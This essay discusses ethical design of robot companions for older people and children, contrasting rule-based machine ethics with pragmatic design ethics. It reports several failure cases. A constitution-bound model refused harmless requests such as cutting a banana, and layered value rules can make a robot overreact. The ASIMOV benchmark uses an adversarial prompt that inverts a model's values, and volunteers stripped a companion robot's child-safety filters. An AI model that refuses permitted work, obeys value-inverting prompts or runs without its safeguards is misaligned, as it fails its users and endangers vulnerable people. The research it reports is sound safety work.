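# Pragmatic ethical design for robot companions, and whether design ethics can cover machines that interact with people

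## What robot companions are, and two ways to make them ethical

A robot companion is a physical robot that keeps a person company, or supports them in daily life, through social interaction. Companies and research institutes have built them for older people, children and people with disabilities, in the shape of animals, dolls, small humanoids and table lamps. The definition excludes robot vacuum cleaners, which move about the house by themselves but whose work involves no social interaction. It also excludes Addison, a healthcare companion described by the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre. Addison asks people whether they have taken their medication and eaten well, but it appears on ten-inch screens around the home and has no body.

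Paro is an early robot companion in animal form. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology developed it as a baby harp seal for hospitals and nursing homes. It cries for attention and responds to its name. Stroking it reinforces whatever it did just before, so it gradually comes to behave in ways its holder likes. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, count Paro among the therapeutic robots meant to reduce anxiety without drugs in older people with dementia, often in shared care. People disagree about whether that comfort depends on deception.

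Hyodol, from South Korea, is a soft fabric doll that looks and talks like a seven-year-old grandchild. Its owner pats its head or back, and it reminds the owner to take medicines. Its sensors also track the owner's movements for a second user, a guardian who can check on the owner remotely from a phone or computer. About 10,000 of these dolls are in the homes of older South Koreans who live alone, and provincial and county governments have adopted them in response to an ageing population.

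ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, talks using a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It looks like a small desk lamp with a touch screen beside it, and its head swivels and lights up but has no face. Its sensors detect when someone is in the room, and unlike a smart speaker, it starts conversations without waiting for a command. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, reports that it suggests stretching exercises, reminds people to take their medication and connects them with relatives, and that it costs $250 to start plus a subscription from $40 a month. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has used his for about four years. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he felt like a dummy talking to it at first, but then found it was like having somebody living with him. He sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

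In a brochure for Washington State, Intuition Robotics presents ElliQ as a way to support independence and help people stay healthier at home. Eligible people in the state can now get the robot through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, calls this the first full Medicaid reimbursement of a social robot in the country. ElliQ's newer functions include assessing fall risk, detecting changes in behaviour, and alerting clinicians when a check-up seems advisable. Skuler said the company had to shift its case from ElliQ's benefits for older adults to its value to a health plan, which the plan measures as return on investment. A lonely person may therefore accept ElliQ for companionship while an insurer pays for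 it partly as a monitor. Because these purposes differ, a designer who wants to build the right values into the robot has to decide whose values to use.

### Ethics for makers and ethics for machines

Robot ethics, in its usual broad sense, concerns what people do, such as what robots engineers build, which ones companies sell, and how families and care homes use them. Machine ethics tries to give machines themselves the ability to make moral judgements or follow moral principles. Writers do not always use the two names this way. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), uses "robot ethics" for the project that most others call machine ethics.

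Design ethics concerns human conduct, specifically how people settle moral questions about a technology by deciding on its features, its functions and the conditions of its use. ElliQ illustrates all three. Its developers believed that a robot should not aim to pass for a human in conversation, and this belief shaped the product, which looks like a lamp. The robot cannot open or manage its user's financial data, even if the user asks it to. If a relative suggests a goal, such as more exercise, it takes effect only if the user agrees. These details come from Berlinger and colleagues, who analysed the company's ethical guidance. Two of the seven authors work for the company, one of them as its chief executive, so their paper is good evidence of what the developers intended but much weaker evidence of how ElliQ behaves in users' homes.

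Conditions of use are easy to overlook because they are not visible in the object. Moxie, a companion robot for autistic children, relied on language models that ran on remote servers. When its maker, Embodied, went out of business in 2024, the robots stopped working, although their bodies had not changed. Volunteers wrote replacement software that removed the child-safety filters, again without changing the robot's body.

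One reason to settle such questions during design is that, according to Berlinger and colleagues, ethical review at the point of purchase or market entry has little effect on how developers conceive and build a system. Hospitals and universities have committees that examine new AI tools, but a robot sold straight to consumers will probably never go before one unless an institution hosts a trial. Intuition Robotics also rejected an internal "ethics police" that would approve every feature, and instead wrote a code based on the questions its team ran into while building the robot. This is close to what philosophers of technology mean by a pragmatic approach, in which design ethics has to be useful to the design team and starts from the case at hand rather than from one chosen moral theory.

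### Moor's four levels

Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent, ranging from machines that merely have effects to beings like us. His scheme is a convenient way to see where design ethics and machine ethics differ.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation benefits or harms people, whether or not anyone intended it. Formosa and Ryan's example in *Making Moral Machines* is an ordinary kettle, which can burn your hand. They note that "agent" is a strange word for a kettle, since it does not act in any meaningful sense.

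An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. The kettle moves up to this level if an engineer adds a circuit-breaker that switches it off when it draws too much current. The engineer thought about safety, but nothing inside the kettle represents harm or the person who might suffer it.

An *explicit ethical agent* does contain such a representation. It has a model of the situation and some principles, rules or virtues in a form it can process, and it can use these to judge what to do, including in situations its programmers did not list. For example, a household robot might weigh the benefit of a pill against its owner's right to refuse it, and act on the result. Moor describes such agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Formosa and Ryan think engineers could already build basic machines that handle moral problems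 in one domain, but they consider general-purpose ones a more distant prospect.

A *full ethical agent* also makes explicit judgements, and it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). In a household, only the people are full ethical agents.

Design ethics aims at implicit ethical agents. Designers do the moral reasoning before the product leaves the factory and build the results into its shape, limits and default settings. Machine ethics aims at explicit ethical agents, which do part of the reasoning themselves. Moor recommends explicit agents because he thinks full ethical agents are too ambitious for now and implicit ones too modest. Machine ethicists want to build machines, usually called *artificial moral agents*, that reason morally about a situation and act on the result without human input at that moment. Formosa and Ryan defend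 this project against Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, whom they read as saying that engineers should stop at the implicit level.

Formosa and Ryan concede that some machines will be hard to classify as either implicit or explicit ethical agents. On their account, a neural network trained on ethical data that adjusts its behaviour to new situations is potentially an explicit ethical agent. ElliQ runs on language models, and its developers have written it a character, including a description of what it will never say or do. This could count as building safety into a product or as giving a machine something like principles. Moor proposed testing a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. That was a demanding test in 2009, but a language model can now produce a fluent justification that may have played no part in producing the act.

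Researchers can build an explicit ethical agent in three broad ways. In a top-down approach, they encode a moral theory or a set of rules, and the machine uses it to work out what to do, for instance by calculating which option has the highest expected utility. In a bottom-up approach, the machine generalises from many examples of good and bad conduct, much as an image classifier learns to recognise cats. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

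### The refused medicine

A case that the robotics website Robohub presented to its readers shows the difference between building values into a robot and programming it to judge. Annie, an elderly woman, lives at home in the care of an advanced robot. Its primary duty is to guarantee her safety and well-being, which includes reminding her to take her prescribed medication. One day Annie refuses to take it.

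Most of the story is realistic. ElliQ and Hyodol already remind people to take their medication. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson described in Scientific American how they gave a robot an ethical principle that determines how often it reminds a patient to take a medicine. AZoRobotics reports that they used Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran that can walk across a tabletop and grasp a pill bottle.

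The case leaves several details unspecified. The medicine may be a painkiller or a drug that keeps Annie alive. She may fully understand what she is refusing, she may be confused, or yesterday's dose may have made her sick. The robot could drop the matter, remind her again in an hour, try to persuade her, or tell someone. Taking the medicine would presumably help her and missing it might harm her, but a competent adult is entitled to refuse treatment, and a robot that reports every refusal undermines that right.

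A machine ethicist asks how the robot should decide what to do after the refusal. Even a good answer would leave open whether the robot should be the one to decide. Moor points out that a robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but that she would probably still prefer, with good reason, to choose it herself.

A designer focuses on the months before delivery, when the company decides who may enter a reminder, how often the robot may repeat it, and whether the robot can contact a doctor or a daughter at all. Berlinger and colleagues describe how Intuition Robotics has answered some of these questions for ElliQ. If the user connects the robot to healthcare professionals, those professionals set the medication instructions. The company's code of ethics commits it to sharing data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. It also requires the robot to take extra care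 with medical details when other people are present, so a reminder should not embarrass Annie in front of a guest. So designers make many of the ethical decisions before an owner ever dismisses a reminder, without knowing which pill it will be for or how she will feel that morning.

Product designers are used to working without knowing who the user will be. An engineer can put a circuit-breaker into a kettle without that knowledge because the kettle does the same thing for everyone. Robot companions behave differently with different people. Paro's behaviour changes with how a person strokes it. ElliQ stores details about the person it lives with and adjusts its suggestions to what that person accepts or turns down. Fierce Healthcare reported that participants in a pilot in two Washington counties engaged with ElliQ 60 times a day on average, and no designer scripted those exchanges. This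 raises the question of whether methods made for products can govern a machine that responds to the person using it.

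## The top-down view: moral rules inside the robot

A machine that responds to its user will eventually meet a situation its designers did not foresee. Annie, the woman in Robohub's case, might refuse her pill because the tablets have changed colour since last month, or because her sister died that morning. Machine ethicists who favour the top-down approach conclude that the robot should carry principles general enough to cover such situations and derive the right act from them. Their reason, given by Badea (2022) in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, is that designers cannot reasonably predict every situation an autonomous system will face and, since there could be infinitely many, cannot write an adequate response to each one beforehand.

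Chess programs already work this way. They use a representation of the board and the legal moves to work out a good move, even in a position no one has played before, instead of storing the right move for every position. Formosa and Ryan take this comparison from Moor to explain how an explicit ethical agent would handle a moral situation. Rules also have an advantage over training by example alone, because people can read them and trace a bad decision to the rule behind it. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, point out that a system that learns how to behave only from its surroundings contains no account of what ethical behaviour is, so nobody can guarantee that what it has learned is ethical.

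### From Asimov's laws to a calculation

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

The plot is about a failure of these laws. A robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch a vital fuel on Mercury, but there is danger at the pool where the fuel lies. He approaches to obey the order, retreats from the danger, and ends up running in circles around the pool. He stops only when a man deliberately walks into the same danger, which triggers the First Law and overrides everything else. The laws are written with a fixed ranking, but in the story they act more like pressures of varying strength,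 so two of them can balance.

Engineers long had a more basic objection. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists' 2009 answer to a question about building the laws into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Machine ethicists therefore looked for moral theories that already resemble a procedure.

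Utilitarianism is the obvious candidate because it judges an act by its good and bad effects, which a computer can add up. The programmer lists the actions open to the robot and the possible outcomes of each. Each outcome *o* has a value *u(o)* and a probability *p(o|a)*, the chance that it occurs if the robot takes action *a*. The expected utility of an action is the sum of *p(o|a) × u(o)* over all its outcomes, and the robot takes the action with the highest expected utility.

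Annie's refusal can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose the expected harm of a missed dose is 5 units for a blood-pressure tablet and 30 for insulin. A second reminder irritates her slightly, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and works half the time. A call to her daughter reduces her independence, which counts as 8 units, and leaves a one-in-ten chance that she misses the dose.

| Robot's action | Blood-pressure tablet | Insulin |
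|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −5 | −30 |
| Remind her again | −1 − (0.5 × 5) = −3.5 | −1 − (0.5 × 30) = −16 |
| Call her daughter | −8 − (0.1 × 5) = −8.5 | −8 − (0.1 × 30) = −11 |

The robot reminds Annie about the tablet and calls the daughter about the insulin, which seems sensible. But if the programmer had set the penalty for calling at 14 instead of 8, the robot would have kept reminding Annie about her insulin without telling anyone.

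The other classic candidate is Immanuel Kant's test of universal rules, under which a person may act on a rule only if they could will that everyone act on it. In the programmed version that Formosa and Ryan describe, the robot first states its plan as a rule with a circumstance, an act and a purpose, such as "when a patient refuses a pill, say that it is a vitamin, so that she takes it". The program then adds to its stock of facts the assumption that every care robot follows this rule, and checks for a contradiction. If every care robot lied about pills, patients would stop believing the robots and the lie would no longer work, so the rule fails and the robot may not act on it.

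This test rejects the lie without anyone having to assign a value to honesty. It helps less with the other options in Annie's case. Reminding her, recording the refusal and calling the daughter might all pass, and the test does not rank them. The result also depends on how the programmer words the rule, since a narrow enough rule ("when a patient named Annie refuses a pill on a Tuesday...") could become universal without much effect on anyone's trust.

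### EthEl and the refused medicine

Michael and Susan Anderson started from several *prima facie* duties, which is what philosophers call duties that are binding unless a weightier one conflicts with them in the case at hand. The Andersons used these duties in EthEl, an eldercare system they presented in *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) at a symposium on AI in eldercare. EthEl has to decide when to remind a patient to take a medicine, when to accept a refusal, and when to notify the overseer, usually a doctor or nurse.

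The decision involves three duties: to prevent harm to the patient, to do her good, and to respect her autonomy. The Andersons score each possible action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In their medical work they ruled out −2 for autonomy, because they would never force a patient to take a treatment. Trying again to change her mind counts as a minimal violation of autonomy, scored −1.

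The scores for harm and benefit change with time. The overseer enters the hour at which the medicine is due, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, and the number of hours before that harm would occur. The overseer also enters the medicine's benefit and how long it takes to lose it. EthEl uses these entries to work out how quickly the scores should change. If missing a drug could do the greatest harm, 2 points, after four hours, the score for keeping quiet on preventing harm falls by half a point an hour, reaching −1 two hours after the missed dose and −2 after four.

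In Annie's case, EthEl's response to the same refusal changes over time. Soon after the dose is due, respect for her choice outweighs the little harm that has built up, so EthEl accepts the refusal for the time being. As the harm or the lost benefit grows, it reminds her again. It notifies the overseer only when she is at risk of harm or of losing a considerable benefit. If the pill is a vitamin that does little good and that she can skip without harm, the scores never rise high enough to trigger a notification, and she can keep refusing it without the overseer being told.

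The scores do not determine how much harm it takes to outweigh autonomy, which the Andersons call the decision principle problem. For *MedEthEx*, an earlier program that advised health workers, Anderson and colleagues used machine learning to extract the principle from cases with conflicting duties. The program received the duty scores for the options in each case and the option that ethicists judged correct, then searched for a principle that reproduced those verdicts. It found, roughly, that health workers should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is less than fully autonomous and the patient faces either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons compare their method to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the result on further cases and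 revises it.

EthEl is therefore a hybrid, because its duties come from moral theory and their weighing comes from expert judgements. Writers classify it differently, and Badea lists it among the bottom-up systems. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, claim success only "in a limited domain", having chosen dilemmas on which ethicists agree. Where experts disagree, the program has no consistent verdicts to learn from.

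*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later extended the method to a whole working day and implemented it in a simulated robot and a real one. In one version, the small humanoid Nao chooses among six actions, including recharging, reminding, warning and notifying, and scores each on seven duties. In one worked example, reminding the patient scores +1 for honouring commitments but −1 for doing the patient good and −1 for keeping the robot ready for use. Notifying the overseer scores −2 on respect for autonomy, a much heavier penalty than a repeated request received in the medical work. Following the learned principle, the robot reminds the patient.

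### Two people and one hole

EthEl has duties to one patient, but Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested what happens when a robot has duties to two people. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), they built the First Law's clause about inaction into a small wheeled robot. Other small robots stood in for people and moved towards a part of the floor that the researchers had designated a hole. Before each move, the rescuing robot used an internal simulator of itself and its surroundings to predict how each possible move would affect it and the others, and it preferred one that kept a "person" out of the hole.

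When one person was in danger, the robot left its route and headed that person off. In 33 further trials, the researchers sent two towards the hole at once. Sometimes the robot saved one, and a few times it saved both. In 14 trials it saved neither, because it kept recalculating as the two moved, turned from one to the other and ran out of time. A rule to stick with its first choice would probably stop the switching, but would not determine whom it should rescue. This closely resembles Speedy's case, except that here the First Law conflicted with itself.

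### Constitutions for robots run by language models

The objection that Asimov's laws are in English no longer applies, because a language model takes English as input. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the word *constitution* for a set of rules in ordinary language at the start of the model's prompt. The model checks each instruction against these rules before the robot acts on it.

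The rules were generated from pictures so that they would cover everyday accidents. A model looks at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposes a dangerous change, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table. An image generator draws the change. The first model then writes harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene, along with a rule that would exclude the harmful ones. One of these rules reads "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A merging step adds a rule to the list only if the list does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. In the next step, called auto-amending, a model generates a case where a rule fails and rewrites the rule to handle it. For example, Asimov's First Law, taken literally, would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

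The ASIMOV benchmark tests how well models apply such rules. Its validation set contains 2,273 instructions, drawn from the altered pictures, from hospital injury reports and from moral dilemmas, many of them out of science fiction. The model says whether an instruction is undesirable, or whether it violates the constitution if it has one, and the score is the share of answers that match human judgements. In a second, adversarial mode, the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but still to obey its constitution. The researchers use this mode to see how much of the good conduct comes from the rules and how much from the model. They obtained these results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

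| Rules in the prompt | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A short "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3% figure is the mean of the two modes. In normal use, the best generated constitution adds only about four points to a model with no constitution, and some of the generated sets score below that model. Amending does not always help either, since ten rounds of it lowered the mean for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the bare model is uneven, because that model had to answer a vaguer question. The figures are better evidence that constitutions protect against a corrupted model than that they supply moral knowledge a good model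 lacks.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models recognise danger and whether they respect the limits of a particular robot's body. Their successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, contains 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images paired with physical constraints. In one written scenario, based on a hospital report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. On average, the three strongest models of September 2025 named the likely type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios. When given a robot's physical limit, such as a maximum load of ten kilograms per arm, and asked to point to objects the robot could safely handle, the models broke the constraint in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models of the sort that could run inside the robot generally did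 worse. Models did better when given more computation to reason before answering.

Newer tests assess how models direct robots rather than how they answer questions. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new reasoning model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. They also report that it follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. In separate work, *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests eight models that turn images and instructions into movement and two reasoning models. It measures their understanding of hazards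 separately from their ability to keep within physical limits.

The claims for Gemini Robotics come from Google DeepMind, the company that built it. Its own model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare. That ban would surely cover a robot that manages someone's insulin. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because passing it does not certify the whole system or settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

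### Conflicting rules and vague words

The oldest way to deal with conflicting rules is to rank them, as Asimov did. Badea's Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS) is a more flexible version that sorts values into layers. An action scores +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on one it demotes and 0 otherwise. In one version of MARS, the computer adds up each action's scores in the top layer and uses the next layer only if there is a tie.

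Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from Carla, who is also diabetic. If the top layer contains only Hal's life, taking the insulin wins at that layer. If it contains both lives, taking the insulin scores +1 for his life and −1 for hers, for a total of 0. Leaving it also scores 0, so the decision depends on the layer below, which contains property, and Hal must leave the insulin alone.

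Layers prevent a deadlock between values of different rank, but they can make the robot overreact to small risks. Badea intends no amount of a lower value to outweigh a higher one. If Annie's life is in the top layer and her independence in the second, then even a tiny risk to her life justifies a call to her daughter every time. EthEl avoids this because it weighs its duties by degree, but it needs experts' verdicts to learn those degrees.

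Vague words cause trouble even when no two rules conflict. In live trials over video, Sermanet and colleagues asked a model with a constitution whether it could cut a banana. It refused because a rule protected fragile items. It also refused to cut an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers consider the first refusal a failure of common sense, but the second a moral judgement on which people disagree. "Harm" is even harder to interpret, since a reminder that embarrasses Annie in front of a guest harms her without physically injuring her.

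One reply is that a good language model interprets a vague rule as a sensible person would. The benchmark partly supports this. The short "good person" rule did better than the long constitution in normal mode, but its score fell much further when the model's sense of good and bad was reversed, because a vague rule depends on the model's own judgment. Longer and more specific rules hold up better, but the best constitution runs to about 300,000 characters, which is a lot for a person to review before giving it to a robot.

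Engineers can also replace the vague word with something a sensor can detect. *VASO* (2026) gives a wheeled robot rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at each moment. One rule requires the robot to stop at the next step whenever it observes people, and another keeps its speed below 0.5. A computer can check a plan against such rules. But a robot companion that stopped whenever it saw a person would be useless, and no sensor measures respect for autonomy.

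### Choosing a theory, and tuning a character

A utilitarian robot might tell Annie that her pill is a vitamin if the lie did enough good, while a Kantian robot would refuse. Someone has to choose between the theories, although philosophers have not agreed on one. Formosa and Ryan reply that builders do not need agreement about everything. All plausible theories condemn killing people for fun, and in healthcare there is broad, though not universal, consensus on the relevant principles. That consensus supports restricting a robot to one domain, as the Andersons do. It helps less with Annie, because it covers the principles but not how to weigh them, and her case depends on the weighing.

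Expectations also differ from place to place. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that an autonomous vehicle would need nearly 200 rules, ordered in several ways, to suit a single locality. They propose giving the robot an adjustable character, an idea drawn from virtue ethics. That tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, judges conduct by the character it expresses and holds that people learn to act well by observing those who already do.

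The simulated robot has two fixed rules. It must not disobey the resident, and if she acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine, it must report this to a care worker. It also estimates how each action affects her wellbeing and autonomy. For autonomy, obeying her scores 1, recording the incident without reporting it scores 0.5, and reporting it scores −0.7. Each further reminder lowers the score by another 0.1. Cases judged by an experienced care practitioner serve as the virtuous example, and the robot looks up the three most similar to the present one. When the practitioner's judgements favour breaking a rule, the robot breaks it only if this fits its character, which is set by how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts.

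The researchers ran four characters through six versions of the refusal. The medicine was a painkiller, a blood-pressure drug or insulin, and the resident had missed either no earlier doses or two. For insulin, every character alerted the care worker as soon as she broke her word. For a painkiller with no earlier misses, they diverged:

- The robot that favoured autonomy and accepted risk followed up twice and then only recorded the refusal.
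- The robot that favoured autonomy but avoided risk kept on reminding her.
- The robot that favoured wellbeing followed up once and then alerted the care worker.

Two ethicists rated the robots' conduct on a scale of 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The other was a 2, for a robot of moderate character that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller. One ethicist also gave middling ratings to two autonomy-focused robots for alerting the care worker about the blood-pressure drug, reasoning that robots with that character should have overridden the expert's opinion.

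The result is an encouraging sign that the robot is predictable, since its conduct changed with the settings and insulin took priority over all of them. It is weak evidence that the robot behaves well, because the ethicists knew each robot's character and judged its conduct partly against that character, and because the simulated resident behaved the same way every time. Ramanayake and Nallur say the system is not intended for real-world use. Tuning the robot does not settle which moral theory it should follow. A care home that sets the autonomy level makes that choice for its residents, and someone still has to decide who may set it.

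### Facts the robot does not have

Even perfect principles can lead a robot to the wrong decision if its information is wrong. The simulated robot detects with good accuracy whether the resident has taken her medicine, and when it only records a missed dose, it treats the omission as deliberate. A robot in Annie's flat might detect her putting the pill in her mouth but miss her spitting it out. It might have no information that yesterday's dose made her sick, or that she is more confused than she was last week. EthEl relies on its overseer for estimates of the likely harm and the hours before it occurs, so its calculation will be wrong if the doctor's figures are out of date.

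Current models are also less accurate when they have to rely on visual input. Jindal and colleagues found that accuracy in recognising risks was 27% lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower for GPT-5. Deception can make the problem worse. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot with no camera that is told to deliver the cake on its back, which is actually a bomb. No constitution can help the robot detect the danger, because the order is harmless according to the only information it has.

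The best reply is to have the robot recognise when it is uncertain and ask, an ability that ASIMOV-Agentic measures. Asking would delay a factory robot by a few minutes. With Annie, the consequences depend on whom the robot asks. She may be the wrong person if she is confused, and asking her daughter would reveal the refusal to the family.

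## The pragmatic view: from values to design requirements

A company can decide whom the robot asks before Annie ever refuses a pill. Engineers make choices like this on every product, whether or not anyone has considered the ethics. In *Ethicist as Designer* (2014), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins describe how a team could make these choices deliberately, with an ethicist as a member. They write about technology in general and take most of their examples from social media, but their procedure also fits a robot companion.

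### Two meanings of "pragmatic"

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a pragmatic ethics that is useful to the design team because, in their view, philosophers tend to value ethics for its own sake, while engineers value it for how it helps their work. An ethicist who ignores this difference comes across as "morality police", and the team doesn't listen.

Their ethics is also pragmatic in that it doesn't start from one moral theory. The ethicist points out which features of a design matter morally, so that the team has to decide about them openly. Suppose an engineer defends a project with the utilitarian argument that it will leave more people better off than they are now. The ethicist might answer that the people it leaves out have a right to privacy or anonymity. The engineer now has to choose between two positions when there had seemed to be only one.

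This everyday sense of "pragmatic" differs from philosophical pragmatism. The American philosopher John Dewey held that moral principles are tools for examining a difficult situation, and that people should revise them based on what happens when they act on them. A designer could follow van Wynsberghe and Robbins's procedure and still believe that moral principles are fixed.

Some design ethicists have borrowed directly from Dewey. The University of Washington's *Pragmatic and Feminist Ethics* page lists an essay called "Values as Hypotheses". The title expresses Dewey's idea that a value is a proposal about what would improve a situation, and that a design tries it out. An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats design as practical ethical inquiry and calls for tools that help designers cope with uncertainty. For example, a team might program a robot to remind its owner to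 take her medicine, hoping to support her independence, then find that she no longer takes any without a prompt. A follower of Dewey would rethink both the reminders and what the team meant by independence.

### From discovering values to trading them off

The ethicist begins by finding out which values are at stake. For van Wynsberghe and Robbins, a value is more than a preference because someone who calls privacy valuable implies that others should value it too, unlike someone who prefers apples to oranges. The ethicist looks for values in the reasons for the project, among the designers and the people the product will affect, and in laws and professional codes.

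Part of this search has already been done for robot companions. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes. They found that the same value often appeared as both a promise and a worry. A robot can make people less dependent on others, but they can also become emotionally or physically dependent on the robot. It can put them in touch with other people or take those people's place. After two focus groups with ethics experts, the researchers turned their list of concerns and values into a web tool for designers. The reviewed publications were written by researchers working in North America and Western Europe, so the makers of a doll for South Korean grandparents would have to look further.

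The ethicist then checks the list, because a team can miss a value or give it the wrong priority. When Google launched its social network Buzz, it built each user's network automatically from their email contacts. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that Google either forgot privacy or ranked it too far below ease of use, and they blame this for the product's failure. Asking users would not always reveal such a gap, because they can overlook a value as easily as engineers can.

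Even a value that everyone accepts needs a definition that suits the product. Researchers collected data on 1,640 Facebook users over four years and released it in 2008 after removing identifying details. They thought this was enough to protect the users' privacy, but the data still exposed some people's affiliations or sexual orientation.

Once a value has been defined, designers still have to turn it into a feature. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticise Mark Zuckerberg's decision to make status updates public by default for 350 million Facebook users, which he justified by saying that social norms had changed. In their view, he consulted at most some of the site's own users and ignored philosophy and the law. A fuller analysis might have led Facebook to keep updates private until a user chose to publish them.

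They also suspect that Zuckerberg understood the norms but valued revenue more, because public posts gave Facebook more information to sell to advertisers. The ethicist's job here is to show the trade-off by comparing possible requirements and what would be lost under each. A robot companion could raise a similar suspicion if a health plan pays for its alerts.

The team moves back and forth between these tasks. If it adds a camera to check whether Annie has swallowed her pill, it must go back and ask what privacy means in her home.

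### Why an ethicist, and why on the team

The best-known method for this kind of work is value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed. According to its website, *About VSD*, the method dates from the 1990s and considers both direct and indirect stakeholders. Annie is a direct stakeholder because she uses the robot, while a guest whose voice its microphone picks up is an indirect one.

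According to *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, the method combines a conceptual investigation that identifies stakeholders and values, an empirical one that consults the stakeholders, and a technical one that adjusts the product. Designers can start from a list of 13 values, reproduced in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, that includes human welfare, informed consent, courtesy and calmness.

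Van Wynsberghe and Robbins read value sensitive design as leaving the ethical analysis to engineers, and they think this asks too much of them. They argue that nobody expects an engineer to do a business manager's work, and that a short course cannot replace years of training in ethics. They add that an ethicist can carry analytical skills from one project to the next, while what an engineer learns about the ethics of one product may not apply to another.

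*A robot with human values*, by Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues, gives this argument some support. It reports a trial of value sensitive design on a robot for farming and food production. The method broadened the technical researchers' view of what the robot had to do besides work, but it gave unclear guidance on conflicting values. An ethicist might have supplied clearer guidance, although the trial did not test this.

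Other ethicists already work in laboratories, but mainly to study how engineers recognise moral problems or to prompt engineers to reflect on their decisions. Their work stays separate from the technical project, though it can still be relevant to a product's design. A "parallel ethics study" accompanied the development of a device that detects epileptic seizures at night. *What Makes a Good Home-Based Nocturnal Seizure Detector?* describes the study as a way to stimulate discussion of values that might interact with design choices. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want the ethicist to go further and share responsibility for the product with the engineers, who therefore cannot leave the moral decisions to the ethicist.

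Joining a design team may not be enough to bring values into the design. Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009), in *Values and Pragmatic Action*, report two attempts of their own that largely failed. In one, Zimmer worked with the designers of a safety system in which cars would broadcast data such as their location and speed ten times a second. Some designers thought encryption protected drivers well enough, others dismissed the threat to privacy, and working groups cancelled their planned privacy workshops.

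Noëmi Manders-Huits was in a stronger position, as one of a group of ethicists invited to join the designers of a system for sharing user profiles between organisations. The ethicists struggled to turn ethical considerations into specifications that the builders could use. When the project needed to speed up, a new management team dropped the ethics.

Manders-Huits and Zimmer note that the successes they knew of came from university laboratories whose members already wanted to design for moral values. They recommend that a values advocate lead by teaching the team and arguing strongly for some choices, which is more than giving advice but less than dictating. Their experience suggests that the advocate also needs managers who will accept a delay. *Ethicist as Designer* contains no trial of its own method, so it cannot show that ethicists who help design the product would do better.

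### Turning a value into a setting

Manders-Huits's group found it hardest to get from a value to a specification. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel divides this step into two, with a norm in between. A value is a general statement of what is worth pursuing, a norm describes what respecting it means in a particular setting, and a design requirement is a concrete property of the product. His standard example is a housing system for hens. In the Amsterdam Economic Board's summary, *Value hierarchy*, the value is animal welfare, the norm is enough living space, and the requirement is 1,100 square centimetres per hen.

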